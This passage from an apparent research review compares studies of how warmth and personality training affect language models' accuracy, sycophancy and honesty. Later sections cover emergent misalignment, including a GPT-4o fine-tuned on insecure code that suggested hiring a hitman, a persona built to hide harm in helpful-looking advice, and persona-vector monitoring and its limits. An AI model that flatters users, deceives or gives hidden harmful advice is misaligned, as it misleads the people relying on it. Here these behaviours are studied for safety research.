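This supports the distribution-shift explanation less than it seems. The training data now included material matching four of the tests. The models also imitated GPT-4o's answers instead of old ChatGPT's, and the smaller dataset meant about 150 training updates instead of 500. Any of these changes could have reduced the damage. There was also no version retrained without the tone, so the effects of retraining and tone can't be separated.

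The training also produced little warmth. CounselBench scores rose by only 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 after warm training on ShareGPT, and Qwen3's fell by 0.39. Making a model slightly warmer with almost no loss of ability doesn't show that making it much warmer would be equally harmless.

The results were mild except on MASK, whose prompts pressure a model to assert something false, for example by asking for a persuasive article proving that the Moon landings were a hoax. Warm training lowered Llama's honesty score from 50% to 27%, Qwen3's from 31% to 22% and DeepSeek's from 68% to 55%. The adaptive versions scored 42%, 51% and 62%. The warm version also scored below the adaptive one in all three models trained on ShareGPT. With 125 items, the smaller differences could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all six going in the same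 direction. These results fit Oxford's explanation better than the one Shi and colleagues favour.

Training Llama to use an adaptive tone lowered its HumanEval score from 43% to 32%, while warm training on the same prompts raised it to 50%. Adaptive training reduced sycophancy, but Llama's answers still agreed with the user on about 90% of the questions.

### Rewarding empathy

Shi and colleagues also ran one preliminary RL experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts about emotional situations, and a second model scored them for empathy. The reward also included a penalty for long answers and a smaller term for general quality. That term included accuracy, which the scoring model judged without a reference answer.

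After 500 steps, the CounselBench score had risen from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA had fallen from 35% to 29% and MASK from 26% to 20%, while GSM8K stayed at 87% and MedQA rose by 2 points. The drop on MASK is seven or eight questions, so it could be chance. The drop on TriviaQA is about twice its standard error, which makes it more credible. The researchers trained only once and had no comparison model with a different reward, so these drops could come from rewarding empathy or from any RL on conversations about feelings.

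### Emotional questions

Oxford's warm models did worst when users were sad. To test how emotion affects accuracy, Shi and colleagues built EmoFact from 1,664 items in ten of their datasets. They added a sentence expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation before or after each question, which gave 13,312 emotional versions. For example, one GSM8K problem about typing speed ends with the user "drowning in despair". Shi and colleagues tested Llama and DeepSeek before and after the warm and adaptive training on 4,803 examples.

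Emotion raised the MASK honesty score in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points, but lowered accuracy on Medical-o1 in five of them. The original Llama did worst, falling from 43% to 29%, and sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering the question.

Emotional sentences may distract the model from its task, which would be a simpler explanation than Shi and colleagues' suggestion that emotion makes models more careful and more honest. The effect depended on where the emotional sentence was placed. When it came before the question, the original Llama's MASK and Medical-o1 scores each changed by no more than a point. When it came last, the MASK score rose from 36% to 60% and the Medical-o1 score fell from 43% to 17%. A model that responds to the user's distress may never write the article about the hoax, so it tells no lie, which would raise its MASK score. It may also never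 give the diagnosis, which would lower its Medical-o1 score.

Oxford's result was about whether sadness harms a warm model more than its original. On Medical-o1, it harmed the originals more. A sad sentence lowered the original Llama's score by 14 points and the warm version's by 5. For DeepSeek, the drops were 9 points for the original and 4 for the warm version. On TriviaQA, the four emotions together lowered the original Llama's score by 4 points and the warm version's by 5, while the original DeepSeek lost 4 points and the warm version lost 1. Overall, these figures don't support the idea that warm training makes models vulnerable to emotional users.

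They don't refute Oxford's result either. The warm models in EmoFact were only slightly warmer than the originals, and their training included Medical-o1 problems. The errors in Oxford's study were largest when a sad user also stated a false belief, a combination that EmoFact tests only in its sycophancy questions. Emotional wording may also have different effects on different tests. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), adding emotional sentences to questions from a sycophancy test changed accuracy by less than 2% for every emotion.

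### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in much more than the choice of control.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, ShareGPT training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Training updates (open models) | about 200 | about 500 |
| Learning rate (open models) | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Models | 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o | three of 8 billion parameters |
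| Control | same conversations, cold replies | same conversations, original replies |
| Answers in the main tests | free text | mostly a letter, a number or an exact phrase |

Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how much training changed the weights. By this measure, Shi and colleagues trained about five times as heavily as Ibrahim and colleagues, and they used only small models, so retraining damage was likely. Ibrahim and colleagues trained lightly and used mostly larger models, so retraining should do less harm and the effect of tone should be easier to see.

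The tests also differ in what they can detect. The original models in the later study already sided with the user on 94% to 96% of the sycophancy questions, so warmth could hardly raise that rate. Those questions also ask for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, where agreeing with the user isn't a factual error, whereas Oxford's false-belief tests used questions with known answers. The later study therefore provides little evidence about whether warm models accept more of their users' mistakes.

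The system prompt may have weakened the warm tone during testing. In their RL experiment, Shi and colleagues tested the model under a prompt that forbids emotional language and pleasantries. They probably used the same prompt to test the fine-tuned models, because the original Llama's scores on ten of the eleven tests match its scores under that prompt. The CounselBench scores show that much of the warmth remained despite the prompt, but a companion app would be unlikely to use a prompt like this.

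The cold models are still good evidence that tone has an effect in larger models. Qwen-32b's error rate on plain questions rose nearly 10 points after warm training, while the cold version's stayed close to the original's. If retraining itself had caused the increase, the cold style would have had to improve accuracy by nearly 10 points to cancel it, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Llama-8b, the only model used in both studies, had no cold version, so this evidence doesn't cover it.

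Both studies are probably right about their own conditions, but both generalise too far. Training on ShareGPT can clearly lower a small model's scores without changing its tone. However, Shi and colleagues have not shown that retraining caused the losses in the Oxford study, especially those that occurred when users were sad or mistaken.

### A partial replication

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closest to an independent replication. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,200 ShareGPT exchanges whose replies GPT-4o had rewritten using Oxford's method. They measured responses to harmful requests instead of factual accuracy. After warm training, two of the four models complied with harmful instructions more often than before. The Oxford team had found refusals almost unchanged, but Cheung and Yang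 used a learning rate twenty times as high.

They also trained models on a different kind of warm example, in which GPT-4o had rewritten the users' messages to sound sceptical and blunt, and the replies to stay warm while calming the conversation. These models complied with fewer harmful requests than the ordinary warm models, and all four still sounded warmer than their originals. This suggests that the harm depends partly on what accompanies the friendly wording. Training data that contains warmth only in agreeable conversations has no examples of warm refusals.

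The size of the improvement is uncertain because the scoring program treated stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" as signs of refusal, and a warm model may use them while helping. The study also doesn't separate the effect of tone from the effect of retraining. Cheung and Yang trained one version on the original replies, but they had rewritten the users' messages in its training data. They report MMLU scores only for their own method, which lowered the scores by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

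### An experiment to decide between them

The easiest useful experiment would add one arm to the Oxford study. Ibrahim and colleagues still have the original replies that GPT-4o rewrote, so they could train Qwen-32b and Llama-70b on those replies with the same settings, then ask the same free-text questions. Retraining would be the cause if the new models lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones, but not if they stayed about as accurate as the original models.

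In a better experiment, each model would first answer the ShareGPT prompts itself instead of using ChatGPT's old replies, so its training data would start from answers it already tends to give. GPT-4o would then rewrite every answer in three ways, as a neutral paraphrase, in friendly wording, and in friendly wording that also validates the user's feelings. Training on the paraphrases would show any damage from retraining and rewriting together. Comparing the result with training on the plain friendly version would show any damage from tone, and comparing the two friendly versions would show any damage from validation. Someone would have to check the facts in far more than fifty of the rewrites.

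The researchers would need to train each version several times, on small and large models, with light and heavy training settings. They should test free-text and fixed-format answers, with and without a sad or mistaken user, and with no system prompt that suppresses warmth. They would also need roughly 1,600 questions for each condition, about three times as many as either study took from TriviaQA, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two models that are right about 80% of the time.

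## Training other traits, and how one trait brings others with it

Some experiments on traits other than warmth trained pairs of models towards opposite ends of a trait, using the same material. This gives them an advantage over the two warmth studies, because comparing the models in a pair cancels out any damage that retraining did to both.

### Thinking and Feeling

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train four small open models towards "Thinking" or "Feeling", two poles of the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. Thinking stands for logic and consistency, and Feeling for empathy and personal values. Each of the 12,159 training pairs held a Thinking answer and a Feeling answer, and each trained model learned to prefer the one that matched its target pole. On a 46-item questionnaire, Llama 3B chose the Feeling answer 63% of the time before training,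 83% after Feeling training and 39% after Thinking training.

The researchers then tested basic abilities with GSM8K, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). Four models, two traits and three tests gave 24 comparisons with the untuned models. Accuracy changed by less than 1.2 points in 22 of them, and the largest drop was 2.25 points. From these tests alone, a developer would have concluded that the training was harmless.

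Tests of judgement gave very different results. Circa contains 32,602 indirect replies, such as answering a party invitation by saying you have an early start tomorrow. The model classifies each reply as yes, no, "it depends" or unclear. Llama 3B answered "unclear" 23.9% of the time before training, 2.7% as a Thinking model and 72.4% as a Feeling model. In CommitmentBank, the model decides whether a speaker holds a claim to be true, false or uncertain. The table gives percentage accuracy on both tests.

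| Model | Circa: untuned | Thinking | Feeling | CommitmentBank: untuned | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 59 | 71 | 24 | 48 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 8B | 28 | 42 | 13 | 33 | 55 | 17 |
| Qwen 3B | 12 | 13 | 9 | 36 | 41 | 26 |
| Qwen 7B | 27 | 29 | 24 | 66 | 67 | 61 |

The Thinking and Feeling versions of Llama 3B are 47 points apart on Circa. Both learned from the same pairs, so retraining itself could explain the gap only if training towards Feeling did far more general damage than training towards Thinking, and the ability tests show no sign of that.

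### Why accuracy fell on some tests and not on others

The training changed how readily the models chose particular answers. Whether this helped depended on how a model had answered before and on how often each answer was right.

"Unclear" is the correct label for at most about 16% of the Circa replies, because Qwen 3B's Feeling version gave that answer 93.2% of the time and was right on only 8.6% of all replies. Llama 3B's Feeling version labeled 72% of the replies "unclear", so it must have been wrong on more than half of the collection.

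On CommitmentBank, the untuned Llama 3B had the opposite weakness, answering "false" 84% of the time. Feeling training cut this to 56% and raised accuracy by 7 points, while Thinking training increased it to 93% and lowered accuracy slightly. The untuned Llama 8B answered "uncertain" 79% of the time. Feeling training increased this to 96% and halved accuracy, while Thinking training cut it to 49% and raised accuracy by 22 points. The same training therefore helped one model and harmed the other on the same questions, which suggests that it did not destroy their ability to understand the questions.

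This kind of shift is less able to change a model's answer to a science question with a settled answer. It can affect BoolQ slightly more, because a model can lean towards "no". Only two changes exceeded 1.2 points, both on BoolQ and in Llama 3B, which lost 2.25 points as a Thinking model and gained 1.65 as a Feeling model. The Thinking version also said "no" and "false" more often on the other tests, so the same leaning may explain its BoolQ loss.

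The stable ability scores are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the untuned Qwen models scored only 12% and 16% on GSM8K, which left little room for a drop. Shi and colleagues measured 87% for Qwen2.5-7B, so something about the test setup probably kept the models from giving answers that the scoring could use.

Llama 3B's GSM8K scores depended heavily on how answers were marked. The main scoring accepted a response if any number in it matched the correct answer, and both trained versions got about 78%. When Liu and colleagues counted only the last number, the Thinking version scored 35% and the Feeling version 13%. Adding a personality prompt, which also told the models to follow the required format exactly, brought both versions to between 53% and 56%. The models could evidently still solve many of the problems, but often ended their responses with a different number.

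The clearest decline was in instruction following. Each of CommitmentBank's 1,009 questions required only a label as the answer. Llama 8B gave only a label 580 times before training, 819 times as a Thinking model and 77 times as a Feeling model. The Feeling model added an explanation to all its remaining answers. None of the three ability tests showed this decline.

Prompting a trained model to adopt the opposite personality did not reliably undo the training. In 102 of 138 comparisons, the prompted model stayed on the same side of the untuned model as before. This count overstates how persistent the traits are, because Liu and colleagues counted cases with no change at all as persistence.

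Thinking and Feeling are ways of deciding as well as speaking, so the training was meant to change some of the model's judgements. The experiment shows that training a personality can greatly change accuracy on some tasks without changing most standard scores, but it isn't evidence that friendly wording would do the same.

### Anxious, agreeable and loving models

In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) also trained models in opposite directions, toward high or low levels of the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. They first trained a model on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' personality scores, then used it to steer the wording of 100,000 short dialogues, half showing a high level of a trait and half a low level. They then trained Llama-3-70B on these dialogues with either SFT or DPO. For DPO, they used the reply showing the opposite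 level as the rejected answer.

The table shows average scores over five kinds of question: social reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness, common sense and general knowledge. The untuned model scored 54.5.

| Trait | SFT, high | SFT, low | DPO, high | DPO, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60.5 | 58.9 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.9 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 60.0 | 61.1 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
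| Agreeableness | 60.4 | 57.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to anxiety) | 58.7 | 61.2 | 36.9 | 57.5 |

All ten SFT models beat the untuned one, including those trained to be careless or disagreeable, so the traits can't explain the improvement. Almost all of it came from the commonsense questions, where scores rose from 54 to an average of 79. Without those questions, the SFT models averaged the same as the untuned model. Such a large jump in every version probably reflects a change in how the models answered the questions, not better reasoning. All ten scored 2 to 8 points lower than the untuned model on TruthfulQA.

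DPO separated the traits much more, presumably because it pushes a model away from one level as well as towards the other. The effect was most dramatic for neuroticism, where the anxious model scored 22.1 in mathematics and the calm one 62.5, compared with 59.8 before training. However, Li and colleagues named the trait in the prompt when they tested the trained models, and the prompt alone cut the untuned model's score to 29.1. Much of the anxious model's drop may therefore come from the prompt leading it to play someone too anxious to do mathematics.

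Agreeableness is the trait closest to warmth, and its results are mixed. With SFT, the agreeable model beat the disagreeable one on all five kinds of question. With DPO, the agreeable model scored 9 points higher on truthfulness but 14 points lower on general knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that agreeableness generally goes with better reasoning, as it does in some studies of people. On average, this holds for their SFT models and for the untuned model with a personality prompt, but not for their DPO models. Their tests also didn't include mistaken or unhappy users, whom an agreeable model might try to please.

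Maiya and colleagues gave five multiple-choice tests to three of their eleven personas to check whether models keep their abilities after the fuller pipeline of DPO followed by SFT. The loving persona validates feelings, the flourishing persona tells hard truths for humanity's good, and the misaligned persona hides harm in advice that looks helpful. They report that only the misaligned persona lost any notable ability.

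Their own figures include an exception in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. Both drops are at least four times their standard error. Gentleness doesn't explain them, because the flourishing persona, which was built to tell hard truths, lost almost as much as the gentle, loving one. A likelier cause is something common to both training runs, such as imitating the teacher's answers. The loss wasn't general, since both versions gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The loving persona lost only half a point on TruthfulQA in Llama 3.1 8B and gained nearly 3 in Gemma 3 4B.

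Training the misaligned persona lowered TruthfulQA scores by 12 points in Llama and 19 in Qwen. The persona's instructions included offering plausible information that might mislead people, so these losses may be an intended result of the training. Overall, the small models kept their abilities after going through this pipeline, as measured by multiple-choice tests. Maiya and colleagues call their evaluation far from comprehensive, and it included no arithmetic or free-text answers.

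### Why traits may move together

Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits their models tended to adopt when given a choice. They offered a model two one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. A second model then inferred the choice from the reply. They used 25,000 such replies to give about 150 traits Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Their character descriptions listed only wanted behaviour, yet training also lowered the scores of opposing traits. Elo scores are relative, so some traits had to fall when others rose, but the traits that fell were the natural opposites of the wanted ones. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the loving persona. The training seems to have selected a whole character instead of a list of separate habits.

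Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to look for such links inside a model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Given a trait's name and a description, an automated pipeline writes prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite. The model answers both sets, and the researchers record its activations. As Lambert explains, the vector is then the difference between the two averages:

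v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

To check a vector, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. The sycophancy vector made the model flatter the user, and the hallucination vector caused it to make things up. Anthropic concentrated on those two traits and "evil", in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

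The same vectors can track the effects of fine-tuning. Researchers run the same prompts through the model before and after training and measure how far the average activation has moved along v. One of Anthropic's training sets contained only school mathematics problems with wrong answers, yet models trained on it became more evil and more sycophantic, and hallucinated more.

Training one trait could bring another with it if their directions in the model's activations overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide, then moving the activations a distance a along the first also moves them a distance ac along the second. If warmth and sycophancy overlapped, training for warmth would therefore bring some sycophancy with it. However, a direction computed as the average difference between two sets of answers captures everything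 that distinguishes them, including length and vocabulary. Two directions might therefore overlap because their example answers share a style, even if the traits have no deeper connection.

Anthropic also used the vectors to screen training data by estimating how far each example would push a model along a trait's vector. The researchers then trained models on real conversations from the LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset, using the examples with the highest estimates, the lowest, or a random selection. The examples that scored highest for sycophancy produced the most sycophantic models. The screening still worked after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Surprisingly, the high scorers included requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination. A company that trains a companion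 app on intimate conversations could therefore make it sycophantic even if none of the replies looks like flattery.

A developer can use a vector against an unwanted trait in two ways. One is to subtract it while the finished model is running, which reversed the changes in Anthropic's tests but lowered MMLU scores. The other is to add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change as much to fit the data. Anthropic calls this method preventative steering and found that it kept the traits down with little or no loss on MMLU.

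That is a small drop, but MMLU did not detect Mistral-Small's losses in the Oxford experiment and might not detect similar ones here. Anthropic was also removing unwanted traits. Keeping a model warm while blocking the sycophancy that may come with warmth is harder, especially if the directions for the two traits overlap.

### Bad advice and insecure code

The most extreme known case of traits moving together did not involve training on tone. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. It told one user who was fed up with her husband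 to consider hiring a hitman. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers was about 50%.

Two controls bear on the dispute over whether tone or retraining is responsible. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become broadly malicious, so retraining on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models trained on the same insecure answers also did not become broadly malicious if the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Because only the implication of the answers had changed, Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind them drives the effect. Their insecure-code models also differed markedly from the controls on TruthfulQA, so the change was not confined to open-ended questions.

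In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on those subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after the harmful training. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of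 the others are active on sarcasm.

This suggests why training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour more widely. A base model has learned to continue text by many kinds of speaker. Wrong advice is more probable from a careless or malicious speaker, so training can easily fit examples of it by making that kind of speaker more active. The speaker's other habits then become more likely too. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) generalizes this idea, proposing that a persona vector gives access to many behaviours that the weights already contain.

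Later work supports the claim that these characters exist before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant directions in models that had never had such training, using random directions as a control. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors change throughout pretraining, with most of the change early on. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to the features behind misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

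OpenAI's researchers found that steering a model with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors, so malice and factual error are at least partly separable. Wang and colleagues chose these features because they controlled misalignment, and they steered hard, allowing up to 10% of answers to become incoherent. Ordinary training for dry humour might barely affect the sarcasm feature, so a developer training a sarcastic assistant might not see the same errors.

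The damage was also easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code cut the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and 120 examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. This suggests that the original training had mostly changed which answers the model gave, without erasing what it needed to answer well. But some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

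The toxic persona feature could also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the behavioural test found no misaligned answers. Those appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and a developer checking a friendlier model may not.

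Warmth training is a much milder case. The rewritten replies in the Oxford experiment were supposed to keep their facts, so they didn't directly teach the models to be wrong. But in both cases, the models may generalize from a few thousand replies to a type of speaker. A speaker who always reassures people may also seldom correct them.

### How far a trained persona spreads

If training does select a character, that character's habits should appear on subjects the training never covered. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They trained five models from several developers on either unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then counted how often the models behaved the same way on that subject and on others. For example, they tested a model trained on dangerous medical advice with questions about cooking, cybersecurity and home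 repairs.

The two rates followed a regular pattern. If p_in is the rate on the trained subject and p_out the rate on another, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads. Each pair of subjects had its own line, and different models fell close to the same line for a given pair. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank mostly moved a model along the line, so gentler training reduced the spread mainly by teaching the trait less well.

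Sycophancy spread almost completely. Its line was close to p_out = p_in, so a model that flattered users on 60% of legal questions would also flatter them on roughly 60% of questions about money or sport. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less carry-over between models when personas were set by prompt.

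Training only some of the layers limited the spread of unsafe advice. For models trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. If training raised the unsafe rate on medical questions from 50% to 84%, a home-repair rate that started at 10% would rise to about 26% with the first slope and about 18% with the second. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

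This is a problem for anyone who wants to confine a personality to the conversations that suit it, as OpenAI found when the style of its Nerdy personality spread. If training on emotional conversations makes a model sycophantic, it will probably give sycophantic medical and legal answers too. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained on openly sycophantic answers. They did not test warmth, or whether a side effect of training spreads as readily as the trait the examples directly teach.

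### What activations can show about warmth and accuracy

Steering experiments can support limited causal claims. If adding a vector to a model's activations makes it flatter people, that change is enough to produce flattery. If subtracting the vector from a tuned model's activations removes the flattery, the tuned model's flattery depended on that vector. Neither result shows that warmth training makes models less accurate by shifting their activations in the vector's direction.

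Mukherjee and colleagues found that steering the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B produced the most unsafe answers. With training, by contrast, the slope fell fairly steadily from the early layers to the late ones. Knowing where steering can produce a trait therefore did not explain how training spreads it.

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while a model is behaving as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait is represented differently when the model adopts another persona, and that this may make monitoring less reliable. When researchers check a warm model for sycophancy, a vector taken from the original model could therefore give inaccurate readings.

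The word "sycophancy" also covers several behaviours. The Oxford models were trained to validate feelings, but emotional validation was rare among the sycophantic answers in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. A low reading on a vector built mostly from other kinds of flattery would therefore be weak evidence that a model trained this way is not sycophantic.

Researchers could use the warm models from the Oxford experiment to test whether sycophancy causes their errors. They could extract a sycophancy vector from both the original and the warm version of Qwen-32b, measure how far warmth training had moved the model, and cancel that movement while the warm version answered questions. An equally large change in a random direction would show how much harm the intervention itself does. If accuracy recovered and the replies still sounded friendly, sycophancy would be a likely cause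 of the errors. The TriviaQA questions would be the most informative because they contain no opinion for the model to agree with. Any errors that remained on them would need another explanation, such as damage from the retraining.

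## Changing the personality with the weights fixed: prompts and steering

Developers can also change how a model communicates without training it, by writing a system prompt or altering its activations while it runs. Because the weights stay the same, any drop in accuracy must come from the tone, or from the prompt or steering interfering with the task, not from forgetting.

These experiments can't measure how much damage retraining adds. If a warm prompt lowered a model's score by 5 points and warm training lowered it by 10, the extra 5-point drop might occur because the trained model is warmer, not because it was retrained.

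### Warm prompts in the two warmth studies

Ibrahim and colleagues gave Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o a system prompt with the warmth instructions that GPT-4o had followed when it rewrote the training replies. The prompt alone lowered accuracy, though by less than training did and less consistently across models and tests. When the user stated a false belief, Qwen-32b lost up to 14 points, about half its worst loss after training (27.5 points), and Llama-70b lost up to 12, about as much as it lost with sad users after training (11.5 points).

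The researchers measured these losses against the unmodified models. They did not test a neutral prompt of the same length, which would have shown whether any long instruction causes some of the loss.

Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-8b. Four form a scale from a plain prompt, which asks for direct, concise answers without emotional language, to one that makes emotional connection the highest priority. The fifth is Oxford's caring-friend prompt, and the last three are meant to limit where warmth applies. The table gives percentage scores on three of the eleven tests.

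| System prompt | GPT-4o-mini: GSM8K | TriviaQA | Medical-o1 | Llama-8b: GSM8K | TriviaQA | Medical-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 73.2 | 60.9 | 39.0 | 66.4 | 43.4 |
| Slightly friendly | 89.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 43.6 | 69.2 | 43.9 |
| Caring | 87.8 | 74.0 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 68.8 | 39.6 |
| Deeply compassionate | 86.1 | 72.0 | 62.1 | 39.0 | 70.2 | 33.7 |
| Oxford's caring friend | 84.6 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 21.7 |
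| Warm on emotional topics only | 90.4 | 74.6 | 61.9 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 46.0 |
| Accuracy before warmth | 88.6 | 73.0 | 61.4 | 45.3 | 68.0 | 46.7 |
| Warmth with guardrails | 90.1 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 33.3 | 67.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4o-mini's arithmetic got worse with each of the first five prompts. Any single drop could be due to chance, but the total drop of 6.9 points is more than five times its standard error. The prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics avoided most of the loss, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from applying warmth everywhere. But that prompt also made the model less empathetic on counselling questions than the plain prompt did (3.35 out of 5 versus 3.67), so it may have protected arithmetic by making the model less warm in general.

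The prompt that produced warmer replies did not produce the larger drop on TriviaQA. GPT-4o rated the replies to counselling questions as more empathetic under the compassionate prompt than under Oxford's (4.73 versus 4.34), yet the compassionate prompt lowered the TriviaQA score by only about a point, compared with 11 points for Oxford's. Unlike the compassionate prompt, Oxford's asks for an informal, chatty style, so the exact-match scoring may account for some of the lost points.

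The plain prompt is not a neutral baseline either. GPT-4o-mini scored 69% on HumanEval's programming tasks with it and between 81% and 84% with six of the other seven prompts, whatever their tone, so the plain prompt probably lowered its score.

### Did the longer prompt help Llama reason?

Oxford's prompt raised Llama-8b's GSM8K score from 39.0% to 64.6%. Shi and colleagues suggest that its detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning, which it otherwise does poorly. Detail alone was probably not enough, because their own detailed prompts lowered the score, to 33.3% with the guardrails prompt and 35.6% with the prompt limiting warmth to emotional topics.

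The model may instead be skipping its working when told to answer directly, as the plain prompt and both of those prompts tell it to, but that doesn't fit all the results. The accuracy-first prompt also asks for direct answers but raised the score to 45.3%, and the compassionate prompt doesn't ask for them but left it at 39.0%. Something specific to Oxford's wording seems to have helped, perhaps its request to write naturally, as if talking to a friend. Counting the steps of working that Llama writes under each prompt would test this.

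The same prompt halved Llama's score on Medical-o1 and lowered its scores by 12 points on MedQA and 16 on TruthfulQA. MedQA and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, but a general failure to give readable choices would also have lowered its LogiQA score, which fell by only 1 point. Warm training on ShareGPT lowered Llama's medical scores by only 2 or 3 points, although the researchers probably tested the trained model under the plain prompt. GPT-4o-mini lost 2 points on MedQA under Oxford's prompt and gained 2 on Medical-o1, so the medical damage seems to depend heavily on the model.

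### Expert personas

Many users tell a model to act as an expert. By Ibrahim and colleagues' definition, this is role-play, not a change of personality, but it uses the same mechanism as a prompt that asks for warmth. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested twelve personas on six open models. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician or a professional writer. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant one. They wrote prompts of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens for each persona.

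In the main comparison, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. A sentence as short as "You are a mathematician" was thus enough to cause about two thirds of the loss seen with the longest version. Longer prompts also had larger benefits. On JailbreakBench, which contains 79 attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, the long safety-monitor prompt raised refusals from 53% to 71%, about twice the gain from the short one.

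To explain both results, Hu and colleagues argue that models learn facts in pretraining and format, tone and refusals in post-training, and that a persona prompt strengthens what the model learned in post-training but disturbs what it learned in pretraining. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that another model scores out of 10, appears to support them. Expert personas matched to the category raised scores for extracting information by 0.65, for science by 0.60 and for reasoning by 0.40, and also helped with writing and role-play. They lowered scores for coding by 0.65 and for humanities and mathematics by less. In one case, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but miscounted the outcomes when told to be a mathematician. However, each category has only ten questions, and the standard errors are mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, so many of these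 differences could be due to chance.

The results for individual models fit the explanation less well. With matching personas, Mistral's average on MT-Bench fell from 8.74 to 7.16, and it got worse at writing, role-play and extraction, all of which should have improved. But Mistral's original score may be wrong. It beat Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics questions, whereas *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen solved 82% of GSM8K problems and Mistral only 45%.

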